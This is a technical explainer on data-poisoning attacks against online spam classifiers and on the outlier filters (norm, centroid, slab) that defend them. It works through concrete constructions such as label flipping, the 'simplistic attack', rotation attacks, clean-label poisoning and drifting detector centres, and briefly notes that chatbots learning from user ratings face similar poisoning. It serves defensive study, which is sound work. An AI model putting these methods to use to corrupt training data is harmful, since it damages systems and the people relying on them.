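# Filtering poisoned data in online learning, and attacks on the data that set up the filter

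## The learner, the poisoner and the filter

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change the model that a machine-learning system learns from them. It threatens any system that trains on material from outsiders. A system that keeps learning after its release faces the threat continuously, because each new batch of training data gives attackers another chance. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. A common protection is a filter, a rule that accepts or discards each example before the model learns from it. Many filters learn from data what a normal example looks like, so an attacker can try to corrupt that data too.

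Gmail's spam classifiers learn from what users do, including which messages they mark as spam, as *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) explains. Spammers can therefore try to poison the classifiers by mislabelling messages. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly flagged huge volumes of spam as "not spam", and that Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. Gmail's defences at that time included a large linear classifier, the type of model that most of the theory below describes. User reports are still important to Gmail, and by December 2024 a new language model was reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*. Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings are open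 to similar attacks, which *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) explores.

Here, "classifier" means the model that sorts the mail, and "filter" means the rule that screens the examples the classifier learns from.

### One false report, step by step

A linear classifier represents each message as a list of numbers, the feature vector x, and holds one weight for each number in a second vector, θ. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and classifies the message by the sign of the total, θ·x. Here, a positive total means spam (label y = +1) and a negative one means legitimate mail (y = −1). If the only two features are the counts of the words "prize" and "meeting", with weights 2 and −1, a message that contains "prize" once and "meeting" not at all scores 2 and goes to the spam folder.

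Logistic loss measures how badly a score fits a label:

ℓ(θ; x, y) = log(1 + exp(−y θ·x))

The loss is close to zero when the score has the right sign and is large, and it keeps growing as a wrong score gets larger. Online gradient descent takes one small step against the gradient of this loss for each arriving example. With logistic loss the step is

θ_new = θ + η · y · x / (1 + exp(y θ·x))

where η, the learning rate, scales every step. The factor 1/(1 + exp(y θ·x)) lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the model is confidently wrong about the example and near 0 when the model is confidently right.

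Now a spammer sends the "prize" message to an account under the spammer's own control and reports it as not spam. The features are (1, 0), the label is −1, and η is 1 to simplify the arithmetic. The factor is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, so the weight on "prize" drops from 2 to 1.12. The weight on "meeting" does not change, because the message did not contain the word. A second identical report lowers the "prize" weight to 0.37 and a third lowers it to −0.22, after which the classifier delivers the message to the inbox. An honest report of the original message as spam would have had a factor of only 0.12, so at the starting weight a false report changes the model about seven times as much as an honest one. Larger updates for labels that contradict the model's prediction also let the learner correct its mistakes quickly, and there is no simple way to keep that benefit while removing the weakness.

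Length matters even more. If the spammer's message repeats "prize" four times, its score is 8, the factor is almost exactly 1, and a single report takes the weight from 2 to −2. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang note in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that one poisoned point can in some cases change an undefended model arbitrarily.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) observed in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* that the example (−x, −y) produces exactly the same step as (x, y). Preventing an attacker from choosing the label therefore gives limited protection where features can take negative values, because the attacker can negate the features instead, provided that the filter lets the negated example through.

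### The filter as a set of acceptable examples

Early attacks in the research literature were often as crude as the fourfold "prize". In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a widely downloaded classifier, in a setting where an organisation retrains it every week or so on all the mail it receives. SpamBayes scores words by counting them and does not use gradient descent, but poisoned data reaches it in the same way. The attack emails contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. Once SpamBayes had trained on them as spam, it treated those words as evidence of spam and began to keep legitimate mail out of the inbox. With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000 messages, most users would have gained nothing by continuing to use the classifier. Almost any check on size would have caught these emails, however.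 When the version built from Usenet postings made up 2% of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original dataset, so each attack email was roughly 300 times as long as an average message.

The theory describes such a check by its feasible set F, which contains all the labelled examples (x, y) that the filter accepts. The learner updates on an arriving example if it lies in F and otherwise ignores it. (Wang and Chaudhuri's 2018 paper uses a variant in which the learner pulls an outlying example back into F instead of dropping it.) Most filters define F by giving each example an outlier score s(x, y) and accepting those whose score is at most a threshold τ. The simplest is the norm filter, which scores an example by the length of its feature vector and discards anything longer than a radius R. With R = 1, the toy classifier would still learn from the message that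 has "prize" once but would ignore the one that repeats it. The attack would still work, but the spammer would need three reports instead of one.

A feasible set contains pairs of features and labels because some rules treat the same message differently depending on its label. A lower τ excludes more poison but also more unusual honest mail, and defenders commonly set it by deciding how much data they are willing to lose. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of removing 30% of the data, while Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, mention removing 5% of each class.

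The attacker can only use poisoned examples from F. Each one moves the weights along its own feature vector, and the attacker needs these updates to add up to the desired change.

### Two attackers

In most analyses, the attacker can add examples but not alter existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this by noting that systems constantly collect new data, whereas an attacker would have to break in to change stored data. It also matters when the damage counts, and Wang and Chaudhuri's 2018 paper separates two cases.

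The semi-online attacker aims to corrupt only the final model, which the learner releases for use after training on a stream. This attacker knows the whole clean stream, including its order, as well as the learning rate and the filter, and may insert up to K examples anywhere in the stream. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2019) define the goal as bringing the final weights within a small tolerance of a target model θ*. In their experiments, the target is the model that the clean stream alone would have produced, with the sign of every weight reversed, so that it is wrong wherever the clean model is right. They place all the poison at the end of the stream so that no later clean examples can undo it.

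The fully online attacker targets a learner that is in use while it learns, such as a tool that predicts share prices, and wants it to make errors throughout the stream. In the 2018 paper, this attacker also knew the entire stream in advance. In the later work's more realistic experiments, the attacker controls a randomly chosen tenth of the positions in the stream. At each one, the attacker sees the current model and must choose an example without knowing which clean examples will follow. In practice, the attacker runs a new semi-online attack at each position, starting from the current model. The attack's success is the number of clean examples the model misclassifies as they arrive.

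This second task is harder in one respect, because clean examples keep pulling the model back between slots. The 2018 experiments did find the semi-online setting more vulnerable. They also found that learners are harmed more when their learning rate decays rapidly, presumably because later clean examples then move the model too little to repair early damage.

### Why the attacker knows the filter

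Both attackers know the filter's rule and its threshold. The usual justification for giving them this knowledge is Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a mechanism's security must not depend on keeping its workings secret. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) adds a practical reason from network security. An attacker who can eavesdrop on the traffic a detector protects will collect nearly the same data the detector trained on, and can use it to rebuild the detector's model.

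Experiments also support the assumption. Koh and colleagues tested existing poisoning attacks, designed without filters in mind, against five common outlier filters, and none got past them. They then designed attacks to evade the filters, which turned out to give less protection than the older attacks had suggested. With the filters in place, poison amounting to 3% of the number of clean points raised the error of a classifier on the Enron spam dataset from 3% to 24%.

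Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge strengthens a proof that no attack can succeed, because the proof then also covers every attacker who knows less. But a successful attack by someone who knows the whole stream is weaker evidence about real spammers, who cannot see future emails.

### Where the filter's parameters come from

An attacker may know a filter without being able to change it. Koh and colleagues write the outlier score as s_β(x, y), where β stands for the information about normal data that the filter needs before it can score anything. For an attacker, the main difference between filters is where β comes from.

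Some filters need no data to set up. The norm filter depends only on its radius R, and another fixed rule accepts only documents made up of words on an approved list. An attacker can craft poisoned data that passes such a rule but can't change the rule itself.

Other filters use class averages computed from an initialisation set, for instance a few thousand messages that staff have checked by hand. The centroid filter scores an example by its distance from the average of its class, and the slab filter measures that distance only along the line joining the two class averages. If the initialisation set is clean, the attacker cannot change these filters, just as they cannot change a fixed rule. Wang and Chaudhuri's 2019 guarantees for both filters assume a clean set.

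They also concede that initialisation sets are rarely entirely clean. Poison in the set shifts the averages before the filter checks any examples, and the attacker can choose the direction of the shift. In the extreme case, there is no separate initialisation set, and the defender estimates β from the same mixed batch of clean and poisoned data that the filter is about to clean, as in the experiments of Koh and colleagues. The defence then depends on poison being scarce. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defences assume only a small poisoned fraction, and concludes that these defences do not suit models that learn one task after another.

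Finally, a filter can keep re-estimating β from the examples it accepts, which is useful because network traffic and spam change over time and a fixed filter becomes outdated. Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that recomputes its centre after every new point. A poisoner who can only send data can still attack this detector, by sending points that lie just inside the accepted region, on the side facing the traffic it ought to block. Each point moves the centre slightly towards that traffic, until the detector accepts the traffic as normal.

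The same rule can therefore work under one arrangement and fail under another. Steinhardt and colleagues found this when they compared filters built on the true class averages with filters that estimated the averages from poisoned data.

### What the attacker wants

The attacks described so far aim to reduce overall accuracy. Researchers call them indiscriminate or availability attacks, and their effect resembles a denial of service. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes them from two narrower kinds. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify particular examples. Nelson and colleagues tried one on SpamBayes. In their scenario, a contractor who wants to hide a rival's bid sends the customer spam full of the rival's company and product names. A well-informed attacker kept the chosen email out of the inbox 90% of the time. A backdoor attack teaches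 the model to associate a hidden pattern, the trigger, with a class the attacker chooses. For example, a spammer might get harmless messages with an odd footer accepted as legitimate, then add the footer to spam.

Attacks also differ in whether they falsify labels, a distinction that *SAGE* (2026) still uses as one of its two main axes. The false "not spam" reports at Gmail flipped labels. The dictionary emails were correctly labeled as spam, so a check of labels alone would have passed all of them.

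The theorems on online filters concern overall accuracy, and specifically whether an attacker can bring the model to a given target. Wang and Chaudhuri leave targeted, clean-label and backdoor attacks to future work. Even with a proof that nobody can reverse the classifier, an attacker might still shift it slightly, enough to misfile one particular email. The guarantees also cover the attacks an operator is most likely to notice anyway. NIST observes that availability poisoning usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, though by then the model has already learned from the poisoned data.

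## Filters fixed in advance: limits on size and trusted labels

The norm filter only limits the length of the feature vector. Wang and Chaudhuri (2019) proved that, whatever the limit, a very simple attack can bring the model as close as the attacker likes to any target, given enough time. They also analysed the case where the attacker chooses the inputs but someone else supplies the labels.

Filters fall into three regimes. In the easy regime, the simple attack reaches its target quickly. In the hard regime, no attack reaches its target, however many examples the attacker sends. All other filters are in the intermediate regime.

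### The simplistic attack

Wang and Chaudhuri call their method the simplistic attack. Let θ_0 be the model at the end of the clean stream, θ* the target, and D the distance between them. Each update moves the weights along the feature vector of the arriving example, so the attacker sends examples that point straight at the target:

1. Before the attack, choose a scale γ, the smaller of R/D and 1/η. The first keeps every example within the filter's radius R, and the second prevents a step from overshooting.
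2. Compute the current model θ_t, which is possible for anyone who knows the learning rate and the stream.
3. Send the feature vector x = γ(θ* − θ_t) with the label +1. If the filter rejects that pair, send −x with the label −1.
4. Repeat until the model is within the tolerance δ of the target.

The method comes from research on machine teaching. In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) asked how a teacher who can see a student model's weights should choose examples to bring the student to the right answer fastest. A poisoner chooses examples in the same way, but to bring the model to a wrong answer. The paper mentions an attacker who feeds fake clicks to a recommendation system and watches how it responds.

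### Why every radius is too large

With x = γ(θ* − θ_t), the update for logistic loss becomes

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + s_t (θ* − θ_t), where s_t = ηγ / (1 + exp(γ θ_t·(θ* − θ_t)))

Subtracting both sides from θ* gives

θ* − θ_{t+1} = (1 − s_t)(θ* − θ_t)

Each example therefore removes a fraction s_t of the remaining distance and leaves the direction unchanged. The examples get shorter as the model approaches the target, so if the first one fits within the radius, they all do.

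It remains to check that s_t cannot fade towards zero. The exponent contains θ_t·θ* − ‖θ_t‖², where ‖θ_t‖ is the length of θ_t. If λ is the length of the target, this quantity can never exceed λ². (Its true maximum is λ²/4, when θ_t is halfway between zero and the target.) So s_t is always at least

s = ηγ / (1 + exp(λ²γ))

After K examples, the distance is at most D(1 − s)^K. It falls below δ once

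K ≥ log(D/δ) / (−log(1 − s))

The argument works for every positive R, so the norm filter is always in the easy regime. Wang and Chaudhuri state the theorem with λ inside the logarithm, but it should be D, because their proof shrinks the distance from the starting model.

Suppose R = 1, the target has length 1, and the clean model is its exact reverse, so D = 2. The attacker wants to get within 0.1 of the target. Then γ = 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, each example removes at least 1.9% of the remaining distance, and 158 examples are enough. At a learning rate of 1, each removes at least 18.9%, and 15 are enough. At the lower learning rate, cutting the final distance by another factor of ten takes at most 121 more examples.

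These are upper bounds. Calculating the updates one at a time gives about 120 examples at the lower rate and 11 at the higher one. An attacker who sends examples of the full length R, instead of letting them shrink, needs only about 40 at the lower rate and 4 at the higher one.

Liu and colleagues showed that the same logarithmic growth also holds for hinge loss, which support vector machines use, and for any smooth, strongly convex loss.

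The norm filter does limit how fast an attacker can move the weights. With logistic loss, no example within the radius can move them by more than ηR, so in the case above an attack needs at least 20 examples at a learning rate of 0.1. Clipping gradients has a similar effect and also works for neural networks. In *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), the learner caps every component of each example's gradient at a value κ, so n added examples change any component of the summed gradient by at most nκ. Such a cap is useful if something else keeps n small, but it only delays an attacker who can keep sending examples.

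### What a smaller radius costs

Shrinking the radius R slows the attack. When R is small, the number of examples needed is roughly 2D/(ηR) × log(D/δ), so halving R about doubles that number. In the example above with a learning rate of 0.1, reducing R from 1 to 0.1 raises the bound from 158 to 1,228 examples.

But the filter applies the same limit to clean data. If all clean examples have length 1, any radius below 1 rejects them all, and the model then learns only from poison. Real data is less extreme, but long examples are often informative, and losing them slows the learning that might have repaired the damage from the poison.

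Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, calculate this trade-off for a regression model whose clean data includes rare, very large values. Their learner shrinks large values to a threshold τ instead of discarding them, but the trade-off is similar. Lowering τ limits the influence of each poisoned example but distorts the clean data more. If the chance that a clean value exceeds u falls off as u^(−q), the distortion shrinks as τ^(−(q−1)), while the effect of the poison grows as τ times the poisoned share of all examples. With plenty of data for each dimension, the best threshold is then proportional to the poisoned share raised to the power −1/q. For q = 2, a defender who expects the poisoned share to be four times as large should halve the threshold.

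Even with the best threshold, poison still adds some error. For q = 2 and plenty of data, this extra error is proportional to the poison share. When the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples, it is proportional to the square root of the share, so removing 99% of the poison reduces the extra error by a factor of ten. A defender cannot choose the best threshold from clean data alone, because it also depends on how much poison to expect.

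### What a size limit needs beside it

The theorem favors the attacker by assuming an uninterrupted run of poisoned examples at the end of the stream and a learner that never forgets. A fully online attacker has to work against clean examples that keep arriving, and two cases from Wang and Chaudhuri show how much this can matter. In both, the radius and learning rate are 1, and the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

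In the first, each input is a single number, either 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. A clean example contains everything there is to learn, so it undoes the damage at once, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the other, there are 10,000 features and each clean example has only one that is not zero. It teaches the model about one weight, whereas a single poisoned example can shift all 10,000. The attacker can then, with probability above 0.99, cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. The filter is the same in both cases and is in the easy regime in both. (It was also the weakest of three filters on real data.)

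Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, removed both of the attacker's advantages. Their linear learner accepts only inputs of length at most 1 and uses weight decay, which multiplies all the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step, so that old poison gradually loses its effect. The attacker sees the current model but has only a fixed probability of supplying each example, between 1% and 5% in the image experiments. Under these conditions, Bose and colleagues can compute a guaranteed upper limit on the long-run average loss, whatever the attacker does. On pairs of classes from three image datasets, the loss under each of the three attacks they tried always stayed below this limit.

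This limit on damage doesn't prove that the attacker will miss a target. It also depends on the settings. With a poorly chosen learning rate and decay, a model trained to predict how helpful people would rate chatbot answers remained vulnerable. The computation also needs the distribution of clean data, which an online learner seldom knows. Bose and colleagues handled this by tuning the settings on related tasks, for example other pairs of digits before training a classifier to tell 1 from 7.

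The direction of the poison matters as well as its size. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied models that learn one batch of data after another, with a penalty for moving far from the previous model. If an attacker poisons a constant fraction of the batches with changes of limited size that average out to zero, a well-chosen penalty still guarantees that the model converges. If the changes consistently shift the data, then for some problems no such penalty can guarantee convergence, even when each change is limited in size, because the learner cannot tell the shift from a genuine change in the data. The simplistic attack is the clearest example of a consistent shift, since all its examples point the same way.

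### When someone else supplies the labels

An attacker can often add inputs but not label them. For instance, a spammer sends an email, and a member of staff decides whether it is spam. Wang and Chaudhuri call the person or program that assigns the labels a labelling oracle. If g(x) is the label the oracle gives to x, the feasible set contains the pairs (x, g(x)) where the length of x is at most R.

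The update depends on the label y and the features x only through their product, so (x, +1) and (−x, −1) produce the same update. The analysis can therefore replace every acceptable example with the single vector z = yx. The set of these vectors is the one-sided feasible set, F′. An attacker can reach a model with K examples from F exactly when they can reach it with K vectors from F′, and F′ is easier to picture because it contains no labels.

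The theorem on labelling oracles has two parts. Let θ_0 again be the model when the attack begins.

- **Rapid attack.** If F′ contains a line segment that starts at the origin and points towards θ* − θ_0, however short, the simplistic attack comes within δ of the target, and the number of examples it needs grows only with log(1/δ).
- **Impossibility.** If some convex set G contains F′ but contains no point in the direction of θ* − θ_0, no attack can ever produce θ*. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.)

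The first part follows from the proof for the norm filter. The remaining distance keeps its original direction, so all the attack's examples lie on one segment from the origin. The attacker can choose γ small enough to fit them into whatever segment the filter accepts.

For the second part, suppose that an attack did succeed. Every accepted example adds a positive multiple of some z_i from F′ to the weights, because the factor η / (1 + exp(θ·z_i)) is always positive. So

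θ* − θ_0 = α_1 z_1 + α_2 z_2 + … + α_K z_K, with every α_i > 0

Dividing both sides by the sum of the α_i makes the right-hand side a weighted average of points in G, which lies in G because G is convex. But the left-hand side still points in the direction of θ* − θ_0, where G has no points, so the attack cannot exist.

The proof holds for any number of examples in any order. It also covers poison inserted partway through the stream, if θ_0 is the model before the stream begins, because the clean examples that the filter accepts are also in F′.

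### Reversal and rotation

If a classifier has two features, the correct label is the sign of the first feature, and the labeller never makes a mistake, then the first component of yx is never negative. F′ is half a disc, which is convex, and no accepted example can lower the first weight. If the clean model is (1, 0), no attacker can move it any closer to a target of (−1, 0).

The same attacker can still ruin the classifier. Inputs with a large second feature and a tiny positive first one correctly receive the label +1, and each raises the second weight. With R = 1 and a learning rate of 1, 21 such inputs move the model from (1, 0) to roughly (1, 3), which is 72 degrees away from the correct direction. If clean inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the error rate rises from zero to 40%. The dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes exploited a similar weakness, since most of their words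 had nothing to do with why they were spam. Correct labels rule out some targets, which the theorem identifies, but an attacker can do serious harm without exactly reversing the correct classifier.

Correct labels also protect less when the model learns from features that the labeller doesn't see. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked an image classifier that learned to tell dogs from fish by retraining only its last layer, which was linear. They made tiny changes to a picture of a dog until the features that the earlier layers computed from it nearly matched those of a particular fish. A person would still label the picture "dog", so the last layer learned to associate that fish's features with dogs.

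One such picture caused the chosen image to be misclassified in all 1,099 trials, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The perfect success rate is partly due to the set-up, which had more trainable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801). When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a smaller network, they needed 50 poisoned images for success rates of up to 60%. In the theorem, F′ must describe the features that the linear layer receives, and a careful human's label for a picture can be wrong for those features.

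### Between easy and hard

In the intermediate regime, F′ contains points in the direction of the target but no segment that begins at the origin. A filter that rejects both very short and very long messages could create such a gap. Wang and Chaudhuri illustrate the consequences with a single-weight model, where the attacker wants to raise the weight from 0.5 to 1 at a learning rate of 1.

If the attacker may send any value up to 10 with the label +1, one example with x = 1.629 moves the weight to the target. If the filter accepts only x = 10, the attack becomes very slow. The model already classifies that example correctly with high confidence, so each update is tiny and shrinks as the weight grows. Wang and Chaudhuri prove that the attacker needs at least 8 examples, but computing the updates shows that the attack takes more than 200. If the only acceptable value is 20, their lower bound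 is 551, and the actual number is over a million.

If the attacker can only choose x = 2.5, the first example raises the weight to about 1.06, and every later one raises it further. Wang and Chaudhuri count the attack as impossible because the attacker can never make the weight exactly 1. But an attacker who would accept an error of 0.1 succeeds with the first example, so impossibility in this sense can mean very little in practice. The gap also doesn't slow the attacker at all if the filter rejects only points shorter than any the simplistic attack would use.

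### Learners that may decline to answer

The rotation attack works because gradient descent keeps adjusting the weights even for examples that the model already classifies correctly. Other learners can make much better use of trusted labels. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a setting in which an attacker may insert any number of inputs into a random clean stream, but all labels are true and some classifier of the chosen type fits them perfectly. The learner may decline to answer, and is penalized for declining only on clean inputs. If it had to answer every time, an attacker could force mistakes indefinitely, even on a problem as simple as finding a cut-off on a line, by always inserting a point whose label can't be determined from the earlier examples.

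The learner in Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, keeps every classifier that agrees with the labels so far. Inserted examples can never eliminate the correct classifier, because their labels are true. For each new input, the learner measures how much uncertainty would remain under either label. If a lot would remain both ways, it declines to answer, and otherwise it predicts the label that leaves more. A mistake therefore leaves the smaller part, which cuts the measure of uncertainty by at least a quarter. The measure starts no higher than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most

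d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

mistakes. Here β is a setting that the defender chooses, and d measures the complexity of the classifiers; for linear classifiers without a constant term, it equals the number of weights. Over T rounds, the learner declines on average at most 2T/β clean inputs. With ten weights, a million rounds and β equal to a million, that means no more than about 480 mistakes and two refusals on clean inputs, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

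This result requires the learner to know the distribution of clean inputs. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, removed that requirement, including for linear classifiers facing an attacker who adapts to the learner's answers, but the learner then faces a trade-off between mistakes and refusals. Blanchard and colleagues later found the best possible trade-off against attackers who fix their inputs in advance. If the learner keeps mistakes to the order of T^a, for a between 0 and 1, it may have to refuse on the order of d·T^(1−a) clean inputs. Ignoring constant factors, balancing the two gives roughly √(dT) of each, or a few thousand in the example above.

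## Centroid and slab filters set up on clean data

A labelling oracle protects the learner by tying each label to the features. Centroid and slab filters do this more roughly, without a labeller. Both compare an example with the average feature vector of its class in the initialisation set, μ₊ for the label +1 and μ₋ for the label −1. A spammer who reports spam as legitimate therefore has to make it look something like legitimate mail. The guarantees below assume that the initialisation set is clean.

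The centroid filter measures straight-line distance:

s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

The slab filter uses the difference between the averages, d = μ₊ − μ₋:

s(x, y) = |d·(x − μ_y)|

Both filters accept an example if its score is at most τ and its length is at most R. The slab score is the example's distance from its class average, measured along the line joining the class averages, multiplied by ‖d‖. The slab's reach, the largest such distance an accepted example can have, is therefore τ/‖d‖.

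Koh and colleagues point out that the centroid filter treats every dimension equally. It may therefore reject a legitimate email that contains a great many gardening words. The slab filter gives those words little weight unless they are much more common in one class than the other.

### Two balls and two layers

The centroid filter accepts examples inside a ball around each class average. The slab filter accepts examples inside a flat layer around each class average, between two parallel planes perpendicular to d. Within that layer, an example can lie as far from the average in directions perpendicular to d as R allows.

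The one-sided feasible set flips every example x labelled −1 to −x. In this form, the centroid filter accepts two balls of radius τ, one around μ₊ and one around −μ₋. The slab filter accepts two layers, centred at d·z = d·μ₊ and d·z = −d·μ₋, where z is an example after this step. These two values always add up to ‖d‖².

If the origin lies strictly inside a ball or slab, that region contains a short segment from the origin in every direction, so the simplistic attack can reach any target.

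### Thresholds for the centroid filter

The centroid filter is in the easy regime when τ exceeds the length of the shorter class average, because one of the balls then contains the origin. For the hard regime, Wang and Chaudhuri draw a plane through the origin, perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker wants to move the model. If both balls lie entirely behind this plane, no accepted example moves the model in that direction, and no attack can produce the target.

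That condition is stricter than necessary on centred data, where the defender has subtracted the overall average from every example, as Wang and Chaudhuri do in their experiments. If the classes are equally common, μ₋ is then −μ₊ and the two flipped balls coincide. A single ball is convex, so Wang and Chaudhuri's general theorem applies to it directly. When the target's direction is more than 90 degrees from μ₊, as in a reversal, the hard regime lasts until the ball reaches the origin, and the easy regime begins immediately afterwards.

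The number of examples an attacker needs changes more gradually. Just past the boundary, the ball extends only slightly beyond the origin, so the attacker must use very short examples. For a reversal, the filter then acts like a norm filter with radius τ minus the length of the class average.

### The slab as a check on labels

An attacker who wants to reverse the classifier has to lower its weight along d. A flipped example z changes that weight in proportion to its height d·z, so the filter is in the hard regime if every accepted height is zero or more. The lowest accepted heights are d·μ₊ − τ in one layer and −d·μ₋ − τ in the other, which gives the condition

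d·μ₊ ≥ τ and −d·μ₋ ≥ τ

Every accepted example then moves the model along +d or sideways. As with the labelling oracle, the result holds wherever the attacker inserts poison in the stream. The easy regime begins when one of the layers contains the origin, that is, when |d·μ₊| or |d·μ₋| is less than τ.

In the hard regime, a classifier with weights d would give every accepted example the label it already has, ties aside. This guarantee comes only from the inner face of each layer, the one nearer the origin. The outer face removes examples that lie unusually far out on their own class's side, which can't help anyone reverse the model.

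Because the two heights add up to ‖d‖², the smaller is at most ‖d‖²/2. A slab in the hard regime can therefore reach at most halfway from one class average to the other, and only if the origin is level with the midpoint. On centred data, the limit is the distance between the averages multiplied by the rarer class's share of the data. In the Enron emails that Steinhardt and colleagues used, 30% were spam, so after centring the slab could reach 30% of the way.

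Without centring, both averages may lie on the same side of the origin. If they are at 3 and 1 on a single axis, then d is 2 and the heights are 6 and −2. Honest examples of the lower class then push the model along −d, and neither guarantee applies for small τ. This can easily happen with word counts, because they are never negative.

### An example with 100 features

Suppose two equally common classes have averages of +1 and −1 on the first of 100 features. Every feature is normally distributed around its class average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best linear classifier uses only the first feature and is wrong about 0.04% of the time.

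Small deviations in 100 dimensions add up, so a typical clean example lies 0.3 × √100 = 3 from its class average, while the origin is only 1 from that average. A centroid filter with a radius of 3.5 keeps 99% of clean examples but is far into the easy regime. For a reversal, it acts like a norm filter of radius 2.5, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the simplistic attack needs at most 107 examples to bring a model of length 1 within 0.1 of its reverse. Reducing the radius to 1 would make reversal impossible, but fewer than one clean example in 10²⁸ would pass the filter.

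The number of dimensions causes the problem. With five features instead of 100, a centroid filter of radius 1 would keep 95% of clean examples and still be in the hard regime.

The slab filter does not use the other 99 dimensions. With a reach of 0.6, or two standard deviations, it keeps 95% of clean examples. Since d has length 2, τ is 1.2, well below 2, the height of both layers. The filter is in the hard regime and would stay there up to a reach of 1, where it keeps 99.9% of clean examples.

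If the averages move to +0.2 and −0.2, a slab with a reach of 0.6 still keeps 95% of clean examples, but both layers contain the origin, so the filter is in the easy regime. To rule out reversal, the defender has to cut the reach to 0.2, which keeps only about half of the clean examples.

The best classifier for these overlapping classes misclassifies 25% of examples, and the slab discards about twice that share of the clean data. The factor of two is exact in this model, because the widest slab in the hard regime removes every clean example beyond the midpoint, which are the ones the classifier gets wrong, and equally many on the far side. The filter therefore discards few clean examples when the classes are easy to tell apart and many when they aren't.

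### Turning the model sideways

The hard regime rules out any target with less weight along d than the starting model, but it doesn't restrict weight at right angles to d, except through the norm limit. In the example with averages at +1 and −1, the error rate depends only on the angle between the model's weights and d. A model with ten times as much weight at right angles to d as along it misclassifies about 37% of clean examples, although its weight along d is still positive.

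Whether an attacker can reach such a model depends on the distance from the origin to the slab's inner face, which can't be determined from the label "hard". Let c be that distance, which is 0.4 for a slab with a reach of 0.6. Every flipped example that passes the filter has a component of at least c along d and a length of at most R. If learning starts with all weights at zero, the model is always a sum of positive multiples of such examples. Its component along d is therefore at least c/R of its length, however much poison the attacker sends.

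The table applies this to the example with R = 4, a limit that almost every clean example meets.

| Reach of the slab | Clean examples kept by the slab | Highest error an attacker could cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 28% |

With a reach of 0.6, the weight at right angles to d can be at most 9.95 times the weight along d, so the model with a ratio of 10 is just out of reach.

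The slab also affects the attacker's speed. Suppose the clean model has a weight of 1 along d and none elsewhere, and the learning rate is 0.1. With a reach of 1, the attacker can send examples exactly at right angles to d, and about 1,800 of them give the model a sideways weight of 10. With a reach of 0.6, every poisoned example must also support the correct direction, and the model soon classifies these examples correctly and confidently, so the updates shrink. About 80 copies of the accepted example with the largest sideways part turn the model by 45 degrees, which raises the error to only 0.9%. Turning it by 63 degrees, which raises the error to 7%, takes about 22,000 copies. An attacker who varies the examples can do better, but getting close to the limit in the table would still take an impractical number of examples.

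A centroid filter in the hard regime restricts rotation much more than a slab filter does, because it limits distance from the centroid in every direction. In the version with five features, a radius of 0.8 would keep 79% of clean examples and hold the error below 2.3%.

Many classifiers include a constant term, which weakens the slab. Programmers often implement this term as an extra feature equal to 1 in every example. The feature has the same value in both class averages, so it cancels out of d. An attacker can therefore shift the constant term and bias the classifier towards one class without affecting the slab score.

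The initialisation set must be large as well as clean. With 100 examples per class, sampling error tilts the estimated d by about 12 degrees when the averages are at +1 and −1, and by about 47 degrees when they are at +0.2 and −0.2. The guarantee applies to the estimated direction, and a model with positive weight along that direction can still have negative weight along the true one, which makes it wrong more often than right.

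Bose and colleagues bound the loss itself, which covers rotation as well as reversal. They pick a function of the model's weights, add its expected change over one step to the current loss, and find the largest value this sum can take over all models and all permitted poison. Over a long run the changes average out to zero, so the average loss can't exceed this maximum. The formula allows any set of permitted examples, so a slab could replace the length limit in their experiments. Someone would still have to find a function for which the maximum is both small and possible to compute.

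### Learners that keep all their data

Online gradient descent is vulnerable to rotation because it never returns to earlier examples. The same slab filter gives far more protection to a batch learner, which trains on the whole dataset until its total loss is as small as possible.

Suppose that in the example with averages at +1 and −1, a support vector machine trains on hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y θ·x), with negligible regularisation. One possible model has weight 2.5 on the first feature and zero elsewhere. For this model, y θ·x is at least 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 on every example that a slab with a reach of 0.6 accepts, so it has no loss on any poison that passes the filter. Its average loss on clean data is 0.0064. The trained model minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned data, so its average loss on the clean data can't be higher than 0.0064. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of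 at least 1, so the trained model gets at most 0.64% of clean examples wrong, however much poison is added.

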